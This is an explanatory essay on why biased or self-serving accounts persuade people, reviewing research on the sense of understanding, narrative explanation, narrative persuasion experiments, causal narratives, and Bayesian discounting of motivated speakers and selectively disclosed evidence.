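A good explanation makes people feel that they understand, and this feeling influences them along with the evidence. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists and other people use this feeling to decide when to accept an explanation, and that it is a poor guide to truth. The ancient physician Galen presumably had this feeling when he wrongly blamed melancholy on black bile.

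Trout traces the feeling of understanding partly to hindsight. Once people know how an event turned out, they feel that they could have predicted it, and so that they understand it. In an example he takes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, investigators of a plane crash may find in the cockpit transcript that the crew was tired, the weather was bad, and someone misunderstood a message. These facts seem to explain the crash, but all of them are common on flights that land safely, so knowing them beforehand would not have let anyone predict it.

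He thinks the other source is overconfidence. In an experiment he cites, people judged which causes of death were more common in the US and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and only 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or longer.

These figures support a weaker conclusion than Trout's. People were far too confident, but they were right more often when they were more confident, so their confidence was some guide to whether they were right. The questions were also about facts, not explanations. Trout accepts that the feeling sometimes accompanies very well supported explanations, such as Darwin's account of the origin of species.

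Telling people to ignore the feeling of clarity would also leave them needing another way to tell when they have thought enough. Scientists can test an explanation against new predictions for decades, but someone deciding how to vote, or whether to sue a hospital, can't look into everything. In *The seductions of clarity* (2021), Nguyen suggests that people often use confusion as a signal to keep thinking and clarity as a signal to stop. This is usually sensible, because real understanding does make things clearer. A person who understands something can sort cases more easily, see connections, produce new explanations and tell others what they know.

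Clarity becomes a dangerous signal when someone can produce it without understanding. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which let a believer explain almost any event with little effort. A manipulator who doesn't care about accuracy can make an account clearer than an honest one, since the honest teller has to leave in the parts that don't make sense. If the pathologist says that the tissue suggests two or three possible causes, and the surgeon says only that these things happen, it is easier to stop asking questions after the surgeon's account. Nguyen presents the idea that people use clarity as a signal to stop inquiring as a plausible hypothesis, and supports it mainly by showing how many observations it would explain.

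### Stories that settle feelings

Velleman (2003) argues in *Narrative Explanation* that a story can give people a sense of understanding without telling them why anything happened. Aristotle tells of a man who murdered Mitys and later died when a statue of Mitys fell on him. The story is satisfying, and many readers will feel that it makes sense, even though anyone who doesn't believe in avenging spirits should find the coincidence hard to believe.

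Velleman argues that a story takes its audience through a familiar sequence of emotions. Fear and hope can start such a sequence because they are unstable and lead to other feelings, while grief and gratification can end one because they tend to last. The murder of Mitys arouses indignation, and the falling statue satisfies it. By the end, the audience has a settled attitude to the whole series of events and may confuse this with knowing how they came about, which Velleman describes as mistaking "emotional closure for intellectual closure". People also tend to believe whichever account explains more. Velleman thinks this is rational when an account explains what caused the events, but not when it has only settled how the audience feels about them.

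The surgeon's account could take the wife from fear through guilt to relief, and it would do so just as well if it were false.

Velleman relies on examples rather than experiments, and he admits that readers may accept the story of Mitys because they like to see murderers punished. He therefore adds the story of Oedipus, whose efforts to escape disaster bring it about. Readers don't want that ending, but they recognize the feeling of being undone by their own efforts, so the coincidences seem less absurd than they should.

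His argument also doesn't show that stories are useless for finding out what happened, since most of them describe causes. *Narrative Understanding* (Prescott-Couch, 2024) discusses *Evicted*, in which the sociologist Matthew Desmond follows tenants and landlords as a novel would. Desmond also gathered eviction statistics from different cities to estimate how much eviction affects inequality and schooling. Prescott-Couch argues that the stories train readers' skills and make them more alert to parts of social life, but aren't a special source of information about causes. Readers can learn from both as long as the stories don't replace the statistics.

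Experimental evidence suggests that arranging facts as a story affects belief. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors turn the evidence into a story of what happened, then choose the verdict that best matches that story. In an experiment they published in 1988, people acting as jurors heard evidence from a murder trial. Everyone heard the same evidence, but each side's evidence was presented either in the order of the events (story order) or in the order witnesses had testified (witness order). The table gives the share who voted guilty.

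| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The share of guilty votes was 47 percentage points higher when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order than when only the defence's was. The participants had nothing to gain from either verdict, so wishful thinking can't explain the difference. Some of it may come from comprehension, because people can't give full weight to evidence they haven't pieced together. Still, the order of the evidence had no bearing on whether the defendant was guilty. Each participant also decided alone, whereas real jurors can help one another reconstruct a case that a lawyer presented badly.

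### When coherence is evidence

But it is often right to prefer a coherent account. Trout quotes the physicist Jean Perrin, who became nearly certain that molecules exist because very different ways of measuring them gave matching numbers. If molecules did not exist, that agreement would have been an extraordinary coincidence. Simplicity can count in favour of an account for a related reason. If an account requires two unrelated accidents, each with a one in ten chance, the chance of both is one in a hundred. An account that requires only one of them starts out ten times as probable, other things being equal.

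Coherence is stronger evidence for an account when the account could easily have turned out incoherent. Suppose a nurse, an anaesthetist and a pathologist each report something that is three times as likely if the surgeon made the join well than if she made it badly. If they worked independently, the likelihood ratios multiply, so the three reports together are 27 times as likely if she made it well. If the surgeon supplies all three details herself, she may have picked them because they agree, and they may be little better evidence than her own assurance that the join was good. Someone who has a stake in an account and already knows the facts can also make the account fit them on purpose.

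Coherence also depends on what the hearer already believes. Trout counts plausibility as part of coherence and points out that people judge plausibility by their own theories. If the wife wrongly believes that leaks always show up within a day, a true account of a leak on the fourth day may seem incoherent to her.

### Relief from having an answer

An explanation can be comforting simply because it is an explanation. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert proposed that people keep attending and reacting to an event they can't explain, but that once they have explained it, they think about it less and their emotion fades.

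In an experiment published in 2005, a researcher gave people in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. All the cards said they came from a "Smile Society" that liked to promote random acts of kindness. Some also included the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?", which made the same text look more like an explanation. About five minutes later, people who had received these cards were less cheerful than the others. The questions added no information, so the impression that the event made sense seems to have weakened their pleasure.

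The effect also appears with unpleasant events. In experiments that Yoav Bar-Anan published with Wilson and Gilbert in 2009, people watched pleasant or unpleasant film clips while repeating phrases that expressed either certainty or uncertainty. Everyone had the same information about the clips, but those who repeated the uncertain phrases reacted more strongly to both kinds. A bad event may therefore feel worse when people feel they don't understand it, and an explanation may help even if it is wrong.

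An explanation can bring this kind of relief without being reassuring. The brother who concludes that the surgeon botched the operation may also feel calmer for having an answer. If the wife accepts the surgeon's account, she gets that relief and is also told she did nothing wrong. Wilson and Gilbert's experiments measured how people felt, not whether they stopped looking for other explanations. But if distress is part of what keeps her asking questions, she may stop before she asks what happened when the surgeon tested the join.

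## How can a biased account persuade people who already have the facts?

Suppose the wife does ask about the test, and the hospital gives her the full record, including the bubbles, the patch, every temperature reading and the pathologist's report. The surgeon can no longer hide facts from the wife but can still interpret them for her. The surgeon might say that small air leaks are common, that the patch held, and that the join failed later because the tissue lost its blood supply. If this explanation seems to make sense of the whole record, the wife may accept it without learning any new facts about the operation.

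Economists have usually studied persuasion between people who know different things. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, instead describe a teller and a hearer who see the same data. The teller proposes an account of how the data came about, and the hearer finds it more compelling the better it fits the data.

### Trading bias for fit

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested a simple version of this model. In it, the hearer adopts the teller's account when

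$$\Pr(h\mid m_T)\ \ge\ \Pr(h\mid m_0)$$

where $h$ is the data that both people can see, $m_T$ is the teller's account and $m_0$ is the account the hearer already holds. Each side of the formula is the fit of one account. A hearer who follows this rule does not ask what the teller gains, or how many other accounts the teller tried before settling on this one. He also accepts or rejects the account as a whole, so if the background convinces him, he accepts the conclusion that comes with it.

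In Barron and Fries's task, an investor wants to know how likely a company is to succeed next year. He and an advisor can both see whether it succeeded (1) or failed (0) in each of the past ten years:

0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1

They also know that the company changed its chief executive once, sometime after year 2 and before year 9, and that the chance of success stayed the same throughout each person's time in charge. An account of these ten years therefore consists of when the change happened, the earlier success rate and the current success rate, though the investor needs only the current rate.

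To find the fit of an account, we multiply together the chances it gives to each year's result. The best-fitting account puts the change after year 4, with a success rate of 2/4 before it and 5/6 since. Its fit is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4\times\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^5\times\tfrac{1}{6}\approx 0.0042$$

The number is small because any particular run of ten results is improbable, but only the comparison between accounts matters. Suppose the advisor gains if the investor is pessimistic, and wants to tell him the current rate is only 1/2.

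| Account | Change after year | Earlier rate | Current rate | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | 4 | 2/4 | 5/6 | 0.0042 |
| Investor's own | Any | 7/10 | 7/10 | 0.0022 |
| Pessimist's, with the best-fitting background | 4 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0.0010 |
| Pessimist's, with a new background | 8 | 6/8 | 1/2 | 0.0028 |

The investor in the table thinks that the change of chief executive made no difference and that the company has succeeded about 70% of the time throughout. If the pessimist dates the change to after year 4, he will reject her claim, because four successes in a row are unlikely at a rate of 1/2. If she dates it to after year 8, she can attribute those successes to the previous chief executive, and her account fits the record better than his. Her claim about the current rate is the same in both accounts, so he is persuaded by the background she invented.

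She would like him to believe in a lower rate, but lower rates fit the data less well. With the change after year 8, the current chief executive has had one failure and one success. If she claimed a rate of 20%, the fit would fall to 0.0018 and the investor would keep his own account. The lowest whole percentage he would accept is 28%. If he had started with a better account, such as a change after year 5 with rates of 3/5 and 4/5, she could not have persuaded him to accept a rate below 68%.

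An optimist could use the same rule in the other direction, leaving the change after year 4 and persuading the first investor that the current rate is 95%. The same ten years can therefore support a convincing account of the company as failing or as thriving, depending on who explains them.

An advisor usually doesn't know exactly what an investor already believes. A more extreme claim gains her more if he accepts it, but he is less likely to accept it, so the model predicts that she will stop short of the claim she would most like to make. It also predicts that she will adjust the background details to recover some of the fit with the facts that her claim loses. An advisor making a pessimistic claim should overstate the earlier rate, and one making an optimistic claim should understate it.

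### What happened when people tried it

Barron and Fries recruited 1,620 people online for several versions of the task. In the two main versions, people worked for ten rounds in groups of three investors and three advisors. An investor's chance of winning a £3.75 bonus rose as his estimate came closer to the true current rate. The advisors in each group were an optimist, who did better if the investor's estimate was high, a pessimist, who did better if it was low, and a neutral advisor, who did better if it was accurate. Investors knew they were equally likely to meet each kind of advisor, but not which kind they had met.

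In one version, with 360 people, advisors knew the true date of the change and both true rates. In the other, with another 360, advisors saw only the same ten years of results as investors, and everyone knew this. The table shows how many percentage points each figure was from the average for neutral advisors.

| | Informed advisors | Uninformed advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists' claims about the current rate | +12.0 | +12.5 |
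| Pessimists' claims about the current rate | −9.8 | −7.0 |
| Optimists' claims about the earlier rate | −3.0 | −5.4 |
| Pessimists' claims about the earlier rate | +2.5 | +7.3 |
| Investors' estimates after meeting an optimist | +5.1 | +4.0 |
| Investors' estimates after meeting a pessimist | −6.4 | −5.6 |

Advisors exaggerated in the direction that earned them money and shifted their account of the background in the opposite direction, as the model predicts. Investors' estimates moved about half as far as the advisors' claims. Investors changed their estimates even when the advisor had no extra information, although an investor who fully allowed for the advisor's motives would have had no reason to do so.

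To test whether fit was responsible, Barron and Fries added a computer program as a second advisor. Investors had to choose between the program's account and the human's without knowing which was which. The program always gave the true current rate, but in four of the five rounds it gave some investors a background that fitted the results as well as possible and others a random one. Investors chose the human's account 7.8 percentage points less often when the program's background fitted well. The results and the program's stated current rate were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the background.

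Another version compared investors who saw an advisor's whole account with investors who saw only the claim about the current rate. On average, the background made no difference. Investors who saw the worst-fitting backgrounds ended up about 3 points further from the advisor's claim than those who saw none, while those who saw the best-fitting backgrounds ended up less than 1 point closer. The evidence for the 3-point figure is weak, but the difference between good and bad backgrounds is clearer. This difference suggests that a teller needs a good background mainly to avoid the damage a bad one does. The surgeon, for example, might lose more by claiming that the fever began after the leak when the charts show otherwise than she would gain from a very neat explanation of the fever.

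The effect of fit was also gradual, unlike in the formula. Barron and Fries estimate that an account that fits half as well as the best one would still beat it about a third of the time in a direct contest. The pessimist's claim of 1/2 would beat the best-fitting account about 26% of the time with the change after year 4 and 39% with the change after year 8.

An account can also influence an investor who doesn't adopt it. In the main versions, investors gave more weight to a year's result when the advisor placed that year after the change, even allowing for their tendency to give recent years more weight. Similarly, the wife might reject the surgeon's conclusion but accept what the surgeon said about when the trouble started, and so pay less attention to the hours before it.

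In the round where the program gave the whole truth, including the background, investors chose the human's account 49% of the time, about the rate expected if they had chosen at random. A third of the human advisors were trying to be accurate, so not all of the accounts investors chose over the program's were attempts to mislead.

### Three protections that failed on average

Barron and Fries tried three ways to protect investors from informed advisors, with 180 people in each. In the first, investors learned in every round whether their advisor was an optimist, a pessimist or neutral. In the second, investors wrote down their own account of the ten years, then heard the advisor's. In the third, advisors knew the true rates and the true date but could not see the ten years of results, so it was harder for them to make a false account fit.

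With no protection, investors who met an optimist or a pessimist missed the true rate by 15.3 points on average.

| Protection | Change in average error (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Investor knows the advisor's incentive | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| Investor forms own account first | +0.5 | 0.9 |
| Advisor cannot see the results | −0.1 | 0.8 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Given the standard errors, the true benefit could be a point or two, but not enough to remove most of the error.

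Knowing the advisor's incentive made investors more suspicious. The gap between the estimates of those who met optimists and those who met pessimists shrank considerably, but the estimates were no more accurate on average. Barron and Fries say accuracy did not improve because about 30% of the accounts from optimists and pessimists were true, and investors could not tell which. Their figures imply that knowing the incentive reduced the average error by about 1.6 points when the advisor had lied, and increased it by 2.4 points when she had told the truth. The increase could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects probably is not.

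It is less obvious why the second protection failed. Investors who had written down their own account changed their estimates more when the advisor's account fitted better than theirs, so they were comparing the two. But an advisor who knows the truth and can see the results can often produce a better-fitting account than an amateur's first attempt. An investor who compares accounts only by fit would then replace his own mediocre account with a biased one.

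All three tests used advisors who knew the truth, so investors who ignored them lost real information. They should lose less by ignoring an uninformed advisor. Barron and Fries (2025) registered a follow-up, *Narrative Persuasion 3*, with 720 people, in which advisors know no more than investors. It repeats the first two protections and adds an explicit warning about conflicts of interest, but the registry entry contains no results. They planned for an 80% chance of detecting a protection that reduced the shift in investors' beliefs from 4.8 points to 2.1, so the experiment could easily miss a smaller benefit. The findings above come from the April 2024 version of the original paper, which Fries lists as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

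### Thin evidence or poor judgment?

Some of the investors' mistakes may not have been their fault, because they had only ten results to go on. With so few, the true account will rarely fit best. If the pessimist in the example is right and the change came after year 8, with rates of 6/8 and 1/2, then the account with the change after year 4 is false, but it still fits about 1.5 times as well as hers. An investor who chose it would have made a reasonable mistake. If the account with the change after year 4 were true instead, and each result had been repeated ten times over, it would fit about 60 times as well as the pessimist's, and investors would have little excuse for choosing hers.

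Having so little evidence also limits how much any protection could help. An investor who knows that the change came after year 5, and reasons perfectly from the five results since then, will still miss the true rate by about 12 points on average. An error of 15.3 points is only about 3 points larger. In the version with informed advisors, though, investors could do better than the data alone allowed if the advisor told them the truth. Their average error was about 9 points larger when she lied.

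But thin evidence can't explain why estimates moved towards whatever an uninformed advisor wanted. In the experiment, every date and every rate was equally likely at the start, and participants knew this. Someone reasoning perfectly would weight every possible account by its fit and average their current rates, rather than pick one. For the ten years in the example, the result is 66%. The evidence about the date is so weak that the most likely of the seven, after year 4, has only a 19% chance of being right, and each of the others has at least an 11% chance. The answer is 66% whether the advisor is an optimist or a pessimist, because neither knows anything that would change it.

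Few people could do that calculation in their heads, however, and an investor who finds the data confusing may sensibly move some way towards the average advisor's claim, since one advisor in three is trying to help. But this also moves him towards claims that an advisor's incentives have distorted. In real cases, people giving an account often know more than their listeners and also choose how to interpret what everyone knows. *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion* (2026), the registration of a study still under way, describes a plan to examine how these two kinds of influence interact.

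A biased account may even help a hearer who had misread the facts. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion into the benefit of replacing the hearer's own account with the true one, and the further effect of replacing the true one with the teller's. If an investor believes a rate is 90% when it is really 60%, and a pessimist persuades him it is 50%, he is much better off than before, though worse off than if she had told him the truth.

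### Finding causes in true statements

Accounts of accidents usually contain claims about cause and effect, and a teller can use these to mislead without misstating any recorded fact. Suppose the hospital finds that patients who are walking by the third day rarely turn out to have a leak. Staff might tell the wife that walking protects the join, which would shift some of the blame to her husband for staying in bed. But the leak may have kept him there, since a patient whose join is already failing may feel too ill to walk.

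Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, studied this kind of mistake with deliberately meaningless data, so that participants had no prior opinions about it. People chose how often to play blue and how often to play green, hoping for the outcome "on". They first saw data about the choice, the outcome and a third item. One dataset amounted to these four cases, all equally common (the item's labels are simplified):

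| Choice | Third item | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Marked | On |
| Blue | Unmarked | Off |
| Green | Unmarked | On |
| Green | Unmarked | Off |

Both colours led to "on" half the time, so the choice of colour did not affect how often "on" came up. Participants also had to pay more the further they moved from an even mix, so the best policy was to play each colour equally often.

Some of them then read that the item is marked only when the choice is blue, that the outcome is always on when the item is marked, and that they should therefore choose blue more often. The first two statements are true. Someone who concludes that blue causes the mark and the mark causes "on" will reason as follows. Blue produces a marked item half the time, and marked items are always on. Unmarked items are on in one case out of three. The chance of "on" after blue therefore seems to be

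$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

while after green, which never produces a mark, it seems to be only 1/3. The mistake is to treat unmarked items as all alike. After blue, an unmarked item is never on.

Another account of the same data also used true statements, but suggested that the choice and the third item affected the outcome separately and that green could counteract an unmarked item. Anyone who believed this account would expect green to do better.

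Both accounts moved people's choices in the intended direction, online and in a laboratory. They still did so when Charles and Kendall made the patterns weaker or harder to see. Charles and Kendall also used datasets without these patterns, where the accounts should have had no effect, and people's choices there allowed them to rule out inattention or a wish to please the experimenters as the explanation. In another dataset, green was better, leading to "on" two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for blue. The account favouring blue still led many people to play blue more often than green.

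People also made these mistakes on their own. About half already leaned towards blue before reading any account, as if they had found the chain of causes themselves. When Charles and Kendall paid people to write advice for later participants, about half of the advice described a cause that did not exist. Those who wrote about a false chain played badly themselves and misled their readers, though they had no reason to deceive anyone. A hearer therefore can't infer a motive from a false account, however well it seems to fit the facts.

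Not everyone tests an account against the data. In an encyclopedia entry on narrative persuasion, Barron and Fries (2024) describe an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, who asked people to choose between causal explanations that each came with a recommended action. About 40% of the students seemed to use the data to rule out explanations, and a markedly smaller share of the general public did. Other common rules were to pick the explanation with the highest promised payoff or the one whose recommended action cost the least. Both rules would favour a reassuring account, because it promises a better outcome or leaves the hearer with less to do.

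### What a rival account corrects

When a biased account misleads people who have the facts, a rival account might correct them. In Barron and Fries's experiment, advisors could see a rival account from the program before writing their own. When the program's account fitted better, the advisors' accounts did too. Optimists and pessimists also exaggerated about 5 points less when they had the best-fitting rival account than when they had the worst, though the evidence for this effect is weaker. The program always gave the true current rate, which a rival with its own motive might not do.

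Competition of this kind favors the account that best fits the data, which is not necessarily close to the truth. In the ten-year example, an advisor who had to beat every rival would put the current rate at 5/6, or about 83%. That is 17 points above the 66% that someone reasoning perfectly would give, while the pessimist's claim of 50% was 16 points below it. The best-fitting account treats every success in a lucky run as typical of the new chief executive, though some were probably due to chance. Fries describes a newer experiment in which people who heard such accounts formed more extreme beliefs and overreacted to recent data.

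Schwartzstein and Sunderam point to another limit. They argue that competition tends to neutralize the data, because it pushes tellers towards accounts that fit very well and therefore change hearers' beliefs very little. The surgeon could say that with tissue like the patient's, the join was certain to leak, however skilled the surgeon. This account fits perfectly because it gives the leak a probability of 1, but it also means the wife can learn nothing about the surgeon's skill from the leak. Suppose the pathologist says, correctly, that about one good join in twenty leaks and about one bad join in five. His account fits worse because it makes the leak improbable either way, but it gives the wife some reason to doubt the surgeon. If she chooses by fit alone, she will choose the surgeon's account even after hearing the true one. In an earlier version of the paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam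 (2019) noted that a wrong account often wins in this way.

Barron and Fries made investors choose one account or the other, but people who can believe both to some extent sometimes do. When Charles and Kendall showed participants the accounts for blue and for green together, the participants' average choices mostly fell between those they made after reading only one. In a follow-up, 92% of participants gave both explanations some chance of being right. Opposite errors can then partly cancel out. The wife might get a more balanced view from hearing both the surgeon and a lawyer who wants her to sue. Hearing the surgeon, the hospital and its insurer wouldn't help in this way if all three would rather blame bad luck.

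The wife would also do better if the surgeon gave everyone the same account. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader with several listeners is more effective when she can send each one a private message, because an account that fits one person's beliefs may not fit another's. The surgeon could emphasize her success with other joins to the wife and the patient's smoking to the brother. If the wife and brother compared what she had told them, they could check whether the two explanations were consistent.

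## How much should a known motive count against an account?

A hearer who judges an account only by how well it fits ignores what the teller gains if she accepts it. To allow for that gain, she has to estimate how likely the teller would be to give the account if it were true, and how likely if it were false. A motive matters mainly because it makes the teller more likely to give the account when it is false.

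### A leak at a chemical plant

Suppose gas escapes from a chemical plant overnight, and the company announces that the leak was harmless. A neighbour already thought so with 60% confidence, because most leaks at the plant have been minor. Her odds that this one was harmless are 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. When she hears a statement, she should multiply those odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{harmless})}{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{harmful})}$$

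All the figures here are invented. Suppose a government inspector sometimes makes mistakes, so he would call the leak harmless with probability 0.9 if it was harmless and 0.1 if it wasn't. His statement would multiply her odds that the leak was harmless by 0.9/0.1 = 9, raising them from 1.5 to 13.5 and her belief to 13.5/14.5, or about 0.93.

The company would call the leak harmless with probability 0.98 if it was harmless and 0.80 if it wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is only 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. Hearing the company's statement raises her odds that the leak was harmless from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.225 = 1.84, and her belief from 0.60 to 1.84/2.84, or about 0.65.

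If she first took the speaker for an inspector and then found out that he worked for the company, her belief should fall from 0.93 to 0.65. This large drop only removes support she thought she had, and she should still be slightly more confident than she was before he spoke, when her belief was 0.60. Even if the company were certain to say "harmless" whatever had happened, the ratio would be 1 and her belief would return to 0.60. The statement would then be uninformative, and she would be wrong to conclude from the motive that the leak was harmful.

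In 1963, when a lawyer told Mandy Rice-Davies in court that Lord Astor denied having had an affair with her, she replied, "Well, he would, wouldn't he?" This was a fair reason to give his denial little weight, but an innocent man would have denied it too, so the denial was not evidence of guilt either.

A self-serving statement is evidence against its own truth only if the teller is more likely to make it when it is false. Suppose the company puts out a press release after 80% of harmful leaks but only 40% of harmless ones, because minor leaks aren't worth the trouble. An unprompted claim that the leak was harmless is then half as likely if true as if false, and this ratio of 0.5 lowers the neighbour's belief in the claim to 0.43. The same claim in answer to a reporter's question would not have this effect, because the company would have to say something either way.

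The result depends mostly on the 0.80. If a heavy fine for false statements reduced it to 0.30, the company's statement would raise her belief to 0.83, even though the company would want to reassure her just as much. She doesn't need to know how much of the 0.80 comes from lying and how much from managers who have convinced themselves that the leak was harmless, because both weaken the statement as evidence in the same way.

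A motive can also be evidence about the event itself. If the company saved money by skipping maintenance, a serious leak was more likely from the start, and the neighbour should begin below 0.60. This adjustment is separate from discounting what the company says afterwards.

### Deriving the discount from the teller's goals

Real hearers don't have figures like 0.98 and 0.80 to hand. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, show how a hearer could work them out from what the speaker wants. Their model covers advice, where the hearer will choose an action $a$. It starts with how much the speaker values each action:

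$$R_{\text{joint}}(a)=\lambda R_L(a)+(1-\lambda)R_S(a)$$

$R_L$ is the listener's reward, $R_S$ is the speaker's, and $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. The speaker then chooses what to say, $u$, by imagining a naive listener who takes advice at face value:

$$P_S(u)\propto\exp\Big\{\beta\sum_a R_{\text{joint}}(a)\,\pi_0(a\mid u)\Big\}$$

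Here $\pi_0(a\mid u)$ is the chance that the naive listener takes action $a$ after hearing $u$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the speaker picks the most useful thing to say. The real listener isn't naive, and reasons backwards from the advice to her own reward:

$$P(R_L\mid u)\propto P_S(u\mid R_S,R_L,\lambda)\,P(R_S)\,P(R_L)\,P(\lambda)$$

Suppose the company can tell the neighbour to stay at home or to leave. She gains 1 if she stays and the leak was harmless, or if she leaves and it was harmful, and 0 otherwise. The company gains 1 if she stays, whether or not the leak was harmful. Let $\lambda$ be 0.2 and $\beta$ be 3, and assume the naive listener always does what she is told.

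If the leak was harmless, "stay" is worth 1 to the company and "leave" 0, so it says "stay" with probability $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{0})$, or 0.95. If the leak was harmful, "stay" is worth 0.8 and "leave" 0.2, so the probability is $e^{2.4}/(e^{2.4}+e^{0.6})$, or 0.86. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.11, so the neighbour's belief that the leak was harmless rises only from 0.60 to 0.62. The table gives the same calculation for other speakers.

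| Benevolence ($\lambda$) | Speaker gains nothing | Speaker gains if she stays | Speaker shares her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The drop from the second column to the third is an example of *explaining away*. When an event has two possible causes, evidence for one makes the other less likely. Wet grass suggests rain, but much less so to someone who has just seen the sprinkler running. Similarly, advice to stay suggests that staying is safe, but less so if the speaker would profit from it. The effect is largest for moderately benevolent speakers, because a pure altruist would ignore the profit and a purely selfish speaker's advice would be uninformative even without a known profit.

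In the last column, the speaker does well only if the neighbour does. The speaker could be a manager whose children live in the same street. Even if he cares about nobody else, he wants her to choose correctly, because the right choice for her is also right for his family.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, which develops the model further, adds another reason why a shared payoff should raise trust. Sometimes the size of the speaker's reward is itself news about the hearer's. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes the link with a number $\rho$. When it is zero or positive,

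$$P(R_L=1\mid R_S=x)=(1-\rho)\times 0.5+\rho x$$

where $x$ runs from 0 for no reward to 1 for a large one. If the two rewards are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0, and a large reward for the speaker leaves the hearer's chance of gaining at 0.5. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the chance rises to 0.9. A patient might reason this way about a clinic that gets a bonus only when its patients recover. Someone who simply trusted speakers less the more they earned would get such cases backwards, and in the experiments that accompany the model, most people did not make that mistake.

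The model also explains how two people can reason well about the same statement and end up further apart, because they hold different views of the company, at least one of which is wrong. If one neighbour puts the company's benevolence at 0.8 and another puts it at 0, advice to stay takes the first to 0.91 and leaves the second at 0.60.

### What the company leaves out

The neighbour would have learned more from the company's silence about the leak than she did from its reassurance. The company stays silent after 2% of harmless leaks and 20% of harmful ones, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Her odds that the leak was harmless would fall to 0.15, and her belief that it was harmless would fall to 0.13.

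Suppose the company says "harmless" and also releases its sensor logs for outsiders to check. It would do this with probability 0.7 if the statement was true and 0.05 if it was false, because the logs would reveal a harmful leak. The ratio is 14, so her odds rise from 1.84 to 25.7 and her belief to about 0.96, higher than it would have been on the inspector's word. The company is as self-interested as before, but it has done something it would rarely do if it were lying.

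If the company withholds the logs, the ratio is 0.3/0.95, or 0.32, and her belief falls from 0.65 to 0.37. A neighbour who never thinks about the logs will stay at 0.65, so it helps to ask what evidence an honest teller would probably have offered. The inference depends on the assumed 0.7 chance that an honest company would release the logs. If the company's lawyers forbid it to release anything, the missing logs are only weak evidence against its account.

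Economists call the extreme version of this argument the unravelling principle. A company with spotless logs will publish them. Hearers will then assume that any unpublished logs have flaws, so the company with the next-best logs will want to publish too, and so on down to the worst. Everyone ends up disclosing, because hearers take silence to mean the worst.

The principle assumes that a company can show all its evidence. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied what happens when it can show only some. In their experiment, an urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. Balls marked A made up 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% in a yellow one. A sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, then chose which of those balls to show a receiver, who guessed how likely the urn was to be red. The sender earned more when the guess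 was higher, and could not fake a ball.

If the sender has only one ball and it is an A, the chance that the urn is red is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If she picks the A from ten balls, the chance is only 60%, because even ten balls from a yellow urn include at least one A about 65% of the time. If she picks it from fifty, the A is almost no evidence of the urn's color, although the receiver sees the same genuine ball in all three cases.

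Letting the sender choose which balls to show can help the receiver. A sender who picks three balls out of ten will have three As to show about 90% of the time if the urn is red and 7% if it is yellow, so three As are strong evidence that the urn is red. Farina and colleagues calculate that the receiver should do better here than when the sender has only three balls and shows them all. With fifty balls, the receiver should do much worse than in either case.

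In the experiment, which had 414 participants, senders who could show all their balls showed only about two-thirds, hiding bad ones. Those with ten or fifty to choose from showed nearly as many as the rules allowed, and mostly picked the best. Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more to choose from, but they still guessed too high. Their errors about hidden and selected balls were similar in size, but selection misled them more overall because it was far more common.

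A law requiring the plant to publish three days of readings would therefore do little if the company could choose the days. Farina and colleagues make the same point about mandatory disclosure in general. The neighbour may also have a harder task than their participants, who knew how many balls the sender had, because she may not know how many sensors there are.

### Why a weak argument can backfire

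The red urn also has slightly more balls marked B than the yellow one (25% against 20%), so a single B drawn at random should raise the chance of red from 50% to 56%. But if a sender with ten balls offers a B as her best, she has no As. That is very unusual with a red urn, so the chance of red falls below 1%.

Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*: a feeble argument for a conclusion can make people believe it less. A juror who hears a prosecutor call one witness with circumstantial evidence may become more inclined to acquit. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain it with a speaker who values an utterance $u$ by

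$$U(u)=\ln P_0(w\mid u)+\beta\,\ln P_0(w^*\mid u)$$

where $P_0$ is what a listener who took $u$ at face value would believe, $w$ is the truth and $w^*$ is what the speaker wants the listener to believe. In this formula, $\beta$ measures how much the speaker wants to persuade. At zero, the speaker only informs. As it grows, the speaker becomes more and more likely to use the strongest argument available, so a listener who hears a weak one can infer that there was probably nothing stronger.

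To test this, Barnett and colleagues invented the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is above or below 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer", and the other wins if the judge says "shorter". Both contestants see all the sticks, and each reveals one to the judge.

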